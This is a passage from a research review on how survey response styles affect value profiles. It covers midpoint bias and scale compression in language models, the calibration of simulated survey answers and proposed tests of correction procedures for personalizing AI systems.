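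The real models scored between 0.58 and 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two models that Wightman and colleagues describe as tending to answer at the midpoint, scored highest. Midpoint answers may account for some of their lead. Wightman and colleagues attach little meaning to a model's absolute score, because it changed noticeably when they resampled the models' answers. They base their conclusions on differences between groups of people, which were much more stable.

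### Differences between groups of people

Averaged over the ten models, agreement was 0.090 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria, 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims, and 0.039 higher for people who felt most comfortable on their income than for those who felt least comfortable. Agreement also rose with education and was about 0.01 higher for women than for men.

Wightman and colleagues checked whether response style explained these gaps. They measured the average distance of each person's answers from the middle of the scale and compared it with the person's agreement with each model. People with more extreme answers agreed clearly less with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. (In the main text, the model that favors the midpoint is Opus 4.7, not 4.6.) They also computed agreement scores for an imaginary model that always answers at the center. These scores differed between social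 groups, but not in the same pattern as the real models' scores. They conclude that extreme answering doesn't explain their main findings, though it may contribute to the results for some groups.

That conclusion seems reasonable for the countries. Country of residence explained 27.8 percent of the variation in people's agreement with Opus 4.6, the most for any model, and 7.3 percent for Mistral Large, the least. If national differences in extremity were the main cause, the percentages for the two models that penalize extreme answers should have been closer.

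Differences in scale use could more easily explain the smaller gaps. If people in one group choose an end point instead of its neighbor on two more questions out of ten than people in another group, their agreement with a model that always picks the midpoint falls by 0.04 on five-point questions, as much as the whole income gap. The effect would be smaller for a model whose answers favor one side, because some of the end-point answers would match the model's. The education gap calls for particular caution because less educated people tend to choose end points more often, which alone would lower their agreement with a moderate model.

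The midpoint model's score also doesn't measure response style alone, because a group with moderate opinions would score high too. Wightman and colleagues instead reason that any group difference in the score must reflect response style, since the model has no position of its own. In addition, the model's answer to the 21 questions with six categories is 3.5, which no respondent could give.

Neither check deals with a shift in a whole country's answers. If everyone in a country answers half a category higher, agreement on a five-point question can change by up to 0.1, more than the gap between Sweden's and Bulgaria's scores. These changes partly cancel out when the model's answers are higher than people's on some questions and lower on others. Wightman and colleagues cite earlier tests of the European Social Survey as evidence that its questions are comparable enough across countries. However,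 those tests supported equal loadings but not equal intercepts, and a score based on the distance between raw answers needs both.

### What each measure of agreement picks up

Researchers also use rank correlation, which compares only the order of the answers, and divergence measures, which compare how often each category occurs. The example below uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when each category occurs equally often in both sets of answers and 1 when the sets have no category in common. A hypothetical person answers five questions on a 1-to-7 scale with 6, 6, 4, 2 and 2.

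| Model's answers | Relation to the person's answers | Agreement score | Rank correlation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 5, 3, 3 | Same opinions, shifted up by 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 | Same opinions, half the spread | 0.89 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | No opinions | 0.77 | Undefined | 0.61 |
| 6, 2, 4, 6, 2 | Unrelated opinions, same scale use | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |

The agreement score depends on both opinions and scale use. The model without opinions scores the same as the one whose opinions are unrelated to the person's, and the two models that share the person's opinions exactly still lose points.

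Rank correlation stays the same when a person's or model's answers are all shifted or stretched, as long as no answers become tied, so it is a good test of whether a model has a user's priorities in the right order. But it can't detect that a model rates every value 5 or 6 while the user rates nothing above 3, and it is undefined for a model that always gives the same answer.

Divergence is nearly the reverse, since it detects differences in scale use but ignores who gave which answer to which question. The model with unrelated opinions therefore gets a perfect score. Jensen–Shannon divergence also ignores the order of the categories, which is why the model without opinions scores better than the one with the right opinions but half the spread. Researchers usually compute this divergence for one question at a time over many respondents, but the same limits apply.

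Centering or standardizing both sets of answers first makes the agreement score less sensitive to scale use, with the limits described earlier.

### Fewer end points and more midpoints

Two audits give detailed evidence on how models use rating scales. Both compare models with the same 263 Lithuanian employees, who had answered 68 questions about work, so the audits aren't independent tests. In the first, *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and job tenure, and had the models answer as each person.

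On average, the models chose end points 22 percentage points less often than the employees did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers averaged 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people. The prompt already included an instruction to use the full range of the scale, because several models had kept answering 3 in pilot runs. Neither explicitly telling the models to avoid these biases nor showing them real people's answers closed the gap.

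Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note that comparisons based on correlation miss this compression. Their overall score combines several measures, including how well the correlations between questions match those in the human data. A baseline that always answers at the midpoint scores 0.10 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for the best model.

The second audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), covers 47 models that write their answers as text and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for every answer category.

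| | People | Median of 47 text models | Range of 14 decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-point answers | 27% | 3% | 0–20% |
| Midpoint answers | 21% | 38% | 22–43% |
| Spread of answers to a question, relative to people | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.24–0.59 |

Newer models may compress the scale more. The median spread was 0.46 for the 11 text models released after the first audit and 0.56 for the older ones. This difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it is only weak evidence, but there is no sign that the compression is lessening as models improve.

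A decision model's scale use depends heavily on how the researcher turns its probabilities into an answer. Suppose a model gives the five categories probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 percent. Rounding the average of 3.15 always gives a 3, while drawing a category at random according to the probabilities gives an end point a quarter of the time. In the audit, random draws brought every decision model's distribution of answers closer to the human one, but made the correlations between questions less like those in the human data. The draws for different questions are independent, whereas a person who chooses the end point on one question is more likely to choose it on the next.

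### Do models agree too readily?

Both audits measured acquiescence with questions worded in opposite directions. The typical text model agreed slightly more than people did, by 0.2 standard deviations of the human index. But models in the first audit ranged from 0.54 standard deviations below the human average to 1.26 above it, and some decision models in the second were as much as 3.5 above it.

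For several decision models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trace most of the apparent acquiescence to misread statements. When answering for employees, Microsoft-Decision-1 rated "I usually resist new ideas" 3.86 out of 5 on average, while the employees' own average was 1.86. It answered most negated statements as if they were positive. Correcting for acquiescence would treat these answers as a habit of agreeing, although the model had probably misunderstood the wording.

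Older models show a different pattern on yes-or-no questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o, classification tasks based on legal texts. In the neutral version, the model chose between two labels, for example whether or not a sentence was a definition. Other versions asked whether the first label was correct, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it. On the 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the second label 1,265 times in the neutral version, but said "no" 2,145 times when asked whether the first label was correct. When asked whether it disagreed with the first label, it said "no" 1,476 times, also more than 1,265. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern.

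The counts seem to fit disacquiescence, a tendency to reject whatever description the question proposes, better than a liking for one word. GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times in the neutral version, so if it were consistent it would have said "no, I don't disagree" that many times, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also gave this answer too rarely, and all five rejected the first label more often when asked directly. These questions have right answers, so the tendency may not carry over to questions about values.

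### Apparent personalities

When researchers give a model a questionnaire to measure its own traits, the model's response style can produce most of the result. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. About half the items for each trait have reversed wording. Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", so across respondents the average answers to the two kinds of item should correlate negatively. The correlations for the five traits were between −.69 and −.82 in people but between +.61 and +.81 across models, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with the opposite kind.

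Meyer and colleagues split each respondent's answers into a trait and a bias, just as the simple acquiescence model separates opinion from acquiescence. Suppose a model answers an anxiety questionnaire on a five-point scale and averages 4.2 on the normal items and 3.8 on the reversed ones, which are 1.2 and 0.8 above the midpoint. Half the difference gives a trait score of 3.2, close to neutral, and half the sum gives a bias of +1. A questionnaire with only normal items would give the model a trait score of 4.2, and one with only reversed items would give it 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. A researcher could therefore make the same model look anxious or calm by choosing which items to include.

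By this method, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. These shares describe differences between respondents, not how much of any one model's answer is bias. They are high partly because the models had similar trait scores. The panel also included many small models, and five of the 56 gave the same answer to every item. The ten commercial models had less bias than the others, but more than the average person.

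The bias was upward in some models and downward in others, so it can largely cancel in an average. This helps explain why the audits found only a small average tendency to agree. The audits also had models answer as particular people, while Meyer and colleagues tested them without assigning a role.

Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the models' answers looked most consistent on those with few or no reversed items, where internal consistency was .85 to .96. On balanced questionnaires, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reversed items, so high internal consistency on it would be poor evidence that a model has stable values. If the bias were equal for all the portraits, centering would remove it from a model's value profile, but the general level of the profile would remain uninterpretable.

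### AI judges

Many evaluations now use a language model as a judge. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for instance, had one rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly each reply expressed each value. When a person and a model both answer a questionnaire, comparing their answers involves two ways of using a scale. An AI judge that rates the model's replies adds a third, because the score also depends on how strongly a reply has to express a value before the judge gives it a 5.

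If the judge shifts and stretches its ratings equally for all values, the rank correlation stays the same, except for ties. But the judge may detect some values more easily than others. Suppose a user cares more about humility than achievement, and a reply expresses humility at level 4 and achievement at level 3. A judge that rates humility two points too low gives it a 2 and achievement a 3, so the reply appears to have the wrong priorities. Absolute distances are even more sensitive to how the judge uses the scale. If a user rates caring 5 and the judge gives a reply that fully expresses it a 3, the agreement score on a six-point scale is only 0.67.

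It isn't safe to assume that a judge compresses the scale just because models do so in surveys. *NaiAD* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, found that a model's ratings from 1 to 5 were more spread out than human ratings on two measures of usefulness to the user. Correcting the ratings with a method that minimizes the average squared error then squeezed them too close together. To restore the spread, the study uses a shift and a stretch:

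new score = human mean + (score − mean score) × human standard deviation ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Rescaled scores below 1 are set to 1, and those above 5 are set to 5. For example, if the original scores have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the human ratings have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0, a score of 3.5 becomes 4.6. A score of 4 would become 5.6, so it is set to 5.

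Adjusting the judge's ratings with a formula gives them the same average and nearly the same spread as the human ratings, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling good responses from bad ones. If the developer uses one formula for all values, a reply's ratings stay in the same order, apart from ties at the ends of the scale. A separate formula for each value could correct a judge that underrates humility, but the developer would need human ratings of humility, and the human raters' own response styles would then become the standard.

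*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a similar way to measure a model's scale use. The researcher subtracts the average human answer from the model's average answer in each experimental condition to get a shift, then divides the variance of the model's answers within conditions by the human variance. A ratio of 0.25 means the model's answers have half the standard deviation of the human answers. Noise and real differences of opinion also contribute to the variance, so the ratio isn't a pure measure of stretch.

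### Restoring the spread of simulated answers

Researchers who use models to simulate a population want the models' answers to vary as much as people's answers do. The simplest way to increase the variation is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more common when it is higher. On a rating scale, this also tends to move the average answer toward the middle.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, avoid this side effect. If *pₖ* is the model's original probability for category *k*, and *rₖ* is the number of that category, the new probability is proportional to

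*pₖ*^(1/*T*) × exp(*β* × *rₖ*)

A temperature *T* above 1 spreads the answers out, and the software chooses *β* so that the average stays where it was. For an invented question with five categories and a temperature of 2, *β* is about 0.28:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 4% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 4.04 | 0.84 |
| Higher temperature only | 5.1% | 10.3% | 19.9% | 36.4% | 28.2% | 3.72 | 1.13 |
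| Higher temperature with *β* | 2.3% | 6.1% | 15.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 4.04 | 0.99 |

Abels and colleagues tested the method on a dozen models, using World Values Survey questions from ten countries. They gave the models descriptions based on real respondents' values, then chose the temperature for each question from human answers to the other questions. They measured the error in the average and the variety of the answers separately, so an improvement in one could not hide a failure in the other. The calibrated answers varied about as much as people's, while the uncalibrated ones varied far less.

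Calibration keeps the model's average, including any error in it. If the model puts a country half a point too high, the calibrated answers will also average half a point too high. The method restores the spread of a population's answers but doesn't recover any particular person's opinion or response style. Abels and colleagues caution that better predictions for a population don't imply accurate predictions for individuals.

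*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a more flexible calibration that moves simulated answers between neighboring categories until each category has the same share as in a reference survey. If 60 percent of simulated answers are "agree" and 40 percent are "strongly agree", but the human shares are 40 and 60 percent, a third of the "agree" answers become "strongly agree". One version does this separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans. The method can correct nonlinear differences in scale use as well as a shift and a stretch, but it needs human answers to the same question being simulated. Because the calibration makes the two distributions match, a close match afterward is not evidence that the model predicted people's answers well.

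## Tests of whether corrections improve value profiles

A correction that makes sense in theory can still make a profile worse. Researchers have therefore applied several corrections to the same answers and compared the results. Most of this work concerns differences between countries, so its criteria don't always suit a system that serves one user.

### Six procedures in 16 countries

He, Van De Vijver and colleagues (2017), in *On enhancing the cross-cultural comparability of Likert-Scale Personality and Value Measures*, collected personality and value ratings from university students in 16 countries. They rescaled the answers with anchoring vignettes, adjusted them for separately measured response styles, ipsatized them, and averaged them across small groups of questions, called item parcels. They also compared statistical models that treat the answer categories as exact numbers with models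 that treat them only as ordered steps.

| Procedure | Internal consistency | Comparability between countries | Agreement with outside facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring vignettes | Higher | Slightly better | No improvement |
| Adjusting for measured styles | Lower | No change | Some improvement for conscientiousness |
| Ipsatization | Lower, most clearly | Worse | No improvement |
| Item parcels | Lower | Slightly better | No improvement |
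| Ordered categories | Not applicable | Better | No improvement |

Every procedure that did well on one criterion failed to improve results on another. None reached scalar invariance, so countries' averages still could not be compared. The vignettes also failed the invariance tests, so students in different countries did not read or rate them the same way.

Correcting for response styles improved agreement with outside facts only for countries' average conscientiousness. This fits *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries*, which also found that response styles may distort how countries rank on this trait. But with only 16 countries, a correlation has to reach about .50 to be statistically significant. The result also concerns a personality trait, so it is weak evidence that the same correction would improve a value profile.

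Jamis He and colleagues advise against applying any of these procedures uncritically. In *A conversation with Jamis He*, published in the European Journal of Personality, the lead author says that the right procedure depends on the research question, and that better question designs, such as forced choice, matter more than correcting ordinary ratings afterward.

### Four corrections on the PISA data

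*An Examination of Different Scale Usage Correction Procedures* (He, Chung and Van De Vijver, 2020) compared four corrections on two questionnaire scales from PISA 2012, answered by students in 64 countries. Two were statistical, ipsatization and an adjustment for extreme response style. The other two, anchoring vignettes and a measure of overclaiming (a tendency to claim knowledge of things that don't exist), used extra questions.

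The average scores and the relationships between variables depended on which correction the researchers used, but what the scales measured stayed the same. *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* found instead that vignettes changed the underlying dimensions, but this may be because it analyzed 12 scales together. PISA had only two sets of vignettes, so several scales shared a set. Sharing vignettes adds a common component to the rescaled answers, which could create a new dimension.

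The corrections changed scores least for girls who had never repeated a grade and for students who were good at mathematics. These students may have had weaker response styles, so there was less to correct. But academically weaker students may also have had more trouble with the extra questions, in which case the corrections added errors to their scores. The size of the change can't show which happened, because a correction can move a score equally far whether it makes the score more or less accurate.

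### Why the criteria disagree

A response style can raise internal consistency because it makes a person's answers to related questions agree more. Suppose each of three answers about tradition is the sum of the person's true value (variance 1), a habit that affects all three equally (variance 0.5) and separate noise (variance 1.5). If a correction removes the habit perfectly, these are the results:

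| | Internal consistency | Correlation of the average score with the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | .75 | .71 |
| After the correction | .67 | .82 |

The score has become less consistent but more accurate. The drop in internal consistency after ipsatization therefore does not prove that the correction made the score worse, though ipsatization can also lower consistency by removing real information.

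The opposite error occurs when a correction adds something to all the answers. Von Davier and colleagues showed that rescaling with vignettes raises internal consistency even for random numbers. In *Anchoring Vignettes* (2016), Primi, Zanon and colleagues tested this with real answers from 8,582 final-year school students in the state of Rio de Janeiro. They corrected self-ratings of conscientiousness and openness with vignettes about the same trait, then with vignettes about the other one.

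| Vignettes used | Consistency of conscientiousness | Consistency of openness | Correlation between the traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .87 | .83 | .36 |
| Each trait's own | .95 | .91 | .18 |
| Conscientiousness for both | .95 | .92 | .74 |
| Openness for both | .93 | .91 | .67 |

Correcting both traits with the same set of vignettes made them look almost like one trait, whereas using separate sets made them more distinct. A developer who checked only internal consistency would miss this problem, because consistency was about as high with the wrong vignettes as with the right ones. In a value profile, shared vignettes could similarly make people who care about tradition appear to care about everything else too.

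A correction can also improve comparability by removing the differences researchers want to compare. If they subtract each country's average from every answer, all the averages become zero, so the intercepts are equal too. The data will then pass that part of the invariance test even if the countries' values differ. Item parcels can hide bias to a lesser degree, because an upward bias in one question and a downward bias in another may cancel out within a parcel.

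### Evidence from outside the questionnaire

The user's choices and behavior, and reports by people who know the user, are stronger criteria because the user's rating habits don't affect them directly. But an outside criterion can still make the wrong correction look better if it is related to some other part of the method.

In the Brazilian study, for example, correcting each trait with its own vignettes raised openness's correlation with a language test from .17 to .20 and conscientiousness's from .11 to .12, but the correlations with mathematics did not change. Students who put the vignettes in the wrong order also did worse on the language test, and the recoding tended to give them lower trait scores, so part of the small gain could come from measuring reading ability. Primi and colleagues controlled for these ordering errors and found that corrected conscientiousness still predicted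 language results slightly better than the raw score had (.09 versus .06), although the corrected analysis used only about a third of the students.

*Personality traits and academic performance* (2021) reached nearly the opposite result with first-year students at a Dutch university. It found that conscientiousness predicted performance, but that the estimates were much larger without the vignette correction, and it interprets the difference as bias in the uncorrected scores. That could be right if students who rate themselves generously also get better grades for some other reason. But vignette ratings contain noise, so the correction adds noise to the scores, which weakens their correlation with everything else. For example, if the added noise has half the variance of the original score, a correlation of .30 falls to .24. So neither a higher nor a lower correlation with grades is enough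 to show that a correction worked.

Reports by friends have a similar weakness if the friends use a rating scale. Friends have their own habits in using the scale, but those from the same country as the user may share some of the user's habits. Asking a friend to choose which of two values matters more to the user would avoid this.

All these correlations compare people with each other, whereas an AI system that follows a user's top values compares values within one person. If a correction subtracts a point from everybody's tradition score, the correlation between tradition and churchgoing stays the same, but tradition drops out of many users' top two. A useful criterion for such a system therefore has to involve trade-offs, such as whether someone gives up a free day for a family ceremony.

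### The closest existing test

No published study appears to have tested how several response-style corrections affect an AI system's replies, although companies may have run such tests privately. Studies of corrections usually examine only the questionnaire scores, which personalization studies usually accept without question.

In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) come closest to the necessary design. Their system turns a person's survey answers into a preference vector of 32 numbers and uses it to steer a language model. They tested it on simulated users with known tastes for spicy and vegetarian food, and on 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. They hid some of the real respondents' answers and had the system predict them from the rest. They also swapped in another person's profile to check that any gain came from knowing the particular person. Knowing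 the individual raised the accuracy of the inferred profiles by 8.7 percentage points on the World Values Survey.

Xu and colleagues didn't test corrections for response style. Their simulated users chose between two meals, so there was no rating scale. For the survey, Xu and colleagues split each scale at its midpoint, which leaves acquiescence in the answers.

Predicting hidden answers would also be a poor test of a correction for acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with most statements. Someone with this habit will probably agree with the hidden statements too, so a profile that records it will predict their answers well. Removing the habit could make those predictions less accurate even if the profile then described the person's values better. Swapping profiles between people doesn't solve this, because the habit, like values, differs from person to person. The hidden answers would need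 to come from a different question format.

### A proposed test with simulated users

A developer could start with simulated users, whose true values are known. The simulation would give each user an importance for each of 19 values and generate 57 questionnaire answers from them, with realistic noise and rounding. Some users would have no response style, and the others would have a shift, a stretch, a preference for the end points or a habit that affects only certain values.

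The users without a response style are needed as a control group, because a correction can only leave their profiles unchanged or make them worse. The simulation should also vary how strongly the true values correlate, since this determined whether centering helped in Rudnev's simulations. It should generate answers from more than one model of response style, because Schoenmakers and colleagues found that a correction looks best when its assumptions match how the data were simulated.

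The developer would then apply each correction to the same answers and count changes at three stages:

1. **Selected values.** The software chooses two targets for each question, and the developer compares them with the targets it would choose from the true values.
2. **Prompt.** The wording can change even if the targets don't, for example when another value moves onto the list of lower priorities.
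3. **Reply.** The model answers each prompt several times, and the developer records which course of action it recommends.

Some results are predictable. Dividing a user's centered scores by their spread, for example, keeps the scores in the same order, so a change in the top two targets would point to a programming error. The interesting comparisons involve corrections that treat values differently, such as separate vignettes for each value or item response models.

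Several replies per prompt are necessary because a model can give different advice each time. If it recommends taking a job in 70 percent of its replies to a prompt, two replies to that prompt will disagree 42 percent of the time, so a single changed recommendation is weak evidence that a correction had an effect. If the share falls from 70 to 50 percent over many replies after a correction, the change in the prompt probably caused it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh generated one reply for each combination of user, dilemma and method, which is enough to compare averages but not to tell whether a particular user's advice changed.

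The developer should score the replies against the true values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compare each reply with the profile the software used to produce it, which is reasonable for testing whether the model follows instructions. In a test of corrections, that comparison would be circular, because if a correction wrongly put tradition first and the model followed it, the reply would still get a high score.

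Much of the material for such a test exists. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote 1,501 dilemmas, each with two short answers that favor different values, and are releasing them with their prompts and code. They can't release the participants' value profiles under the consent terms, but a simulation doesn't need those.

### Errors repaired and errors introduced

An overall accuracy figure can hide the users a correction harms. In the next example, four invented users all value tradition at 5 and freedom at 4, and the software has room for only one of the two. For each value, the correction subtracts the user's rating of a person in a vignette from their rating of themselves. The person in each vignette holds that value at 4.

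| User | Tradition: self, vignette | Freedom: self, vignette | Choice before | Choice after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia has no habit | 5, 4 | 4, 4 | Tradition | Tradition | Still right |
| Emil judges everyone's tradition strictly | 3, 2 | 4, 4 | Freedom | Tradition | Repaired |
| Clara misreads the tradition vignette | 5, 6 | 4, 4 | Tradition | Freedom | Error introduced |
| Samir judges only himself strictly | 3, 4 | 4, 4 | Freedom | Freedom | Still wrong |

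The correction helped Emil and harmed Clara, so the software is still right for two of the four users. Someone who looked only at the accuracy, which is 50 percent before and after, would think the correction did nothing.

The same counts can separate two corrections that look equally good. These figures for 1,000 simulated users are invented to show the calculation, and are not results:

| | Correction A | Correction B |
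|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 690 | 640 |
| Errors repaired | 60 | 110 |
| Errors introduced | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong before and after | 240 | 190 |
| Right before the correction | 700 | 700 |
| Right after the correction | 750 | 750 |

Both corrections raise accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, but B makes 60 people's profiles worse, compared with 10 for A. A developer would probably prefer A, unless B's errors affected only users who barely distinguish between the two values. It would also matter who the 60 people were, because if most of them had answered in a second language, B would be shifting errors onto a particular group.

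The test needs many users. With 152, as in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's evaluation, correction B would repair about 17 profiles and damage about 9, and that gap could easily be due to chance. Choosing targets for simulated users takes almost no computation, so the developer could run tens of thousands. Generating replies takes more, but the developer only needs to do it where two corrections lead to different prompts.

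### Repeating the test with real users

Nobody knows a real user's true values, so the second part of the test needs choices that were withheld from the software. Participants could complete the values questionnaire, the vignettes and a set of unrelated questions that measure response style. Later, they would read some of the released dilemmas and pick one of the two short answers to each. The developer would use each corrected profile to predict these choices and, as before, count the errors that the correction repaired and those it introduced.

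These choices don't involve a rating scale, and they test the order of values within a person. Participants should mostly see dilemmas on which the corrections make different predictions, because the rest can't show which correction is better. The two answers should appear in random order. Repeating a few dilemmas would show how consistently people choose, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. In the food simulation by Xu and colleagues, the simulated users chose with so much randomness that even someone who knew a user's exact tastes could predict only 66 percent of choices.

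Participants could also choose between two complete replies, each based on a different correction, without knowing which correction produced which reply. This is closer to how people would use the system, but they may pick the better-written reply over the one that fits their values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's automatic judge gave replies that favored personal values lower marks for logic than replies that favored social values (3.68 versus 3.86 out of 5), even when only the prompt differed. Participants could therefore prefer a correction that selects caring more often because the model writes better about caring. Hypothetical choices also have no consequences for participants, so records of what they did, such as how they spent their time or money, would be a useful further check.

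A retest would show whether the selected values stay the same. Rahman and colleagues made three parallel short forms of the questionnaire so that participants wouldn't have to answer the same questions twice, and scores on the forms correlated at .79 on average. But a lasting response style would also affect the retest, so a correction that leaves it in could produce profiles that look more stable than those from a correction that removes it. The developer should therefore add a best-worst questionnaire to the second session and check which correction best predicts participants' choices on it.

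The retest should also come before participants receive any personalized advice. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a conversation with a chatbot temporarily shifted people's priorities toward personal values relative to social ones. If participants talked to the system between the two questionnaires, the advice could have caused a change in their profile.
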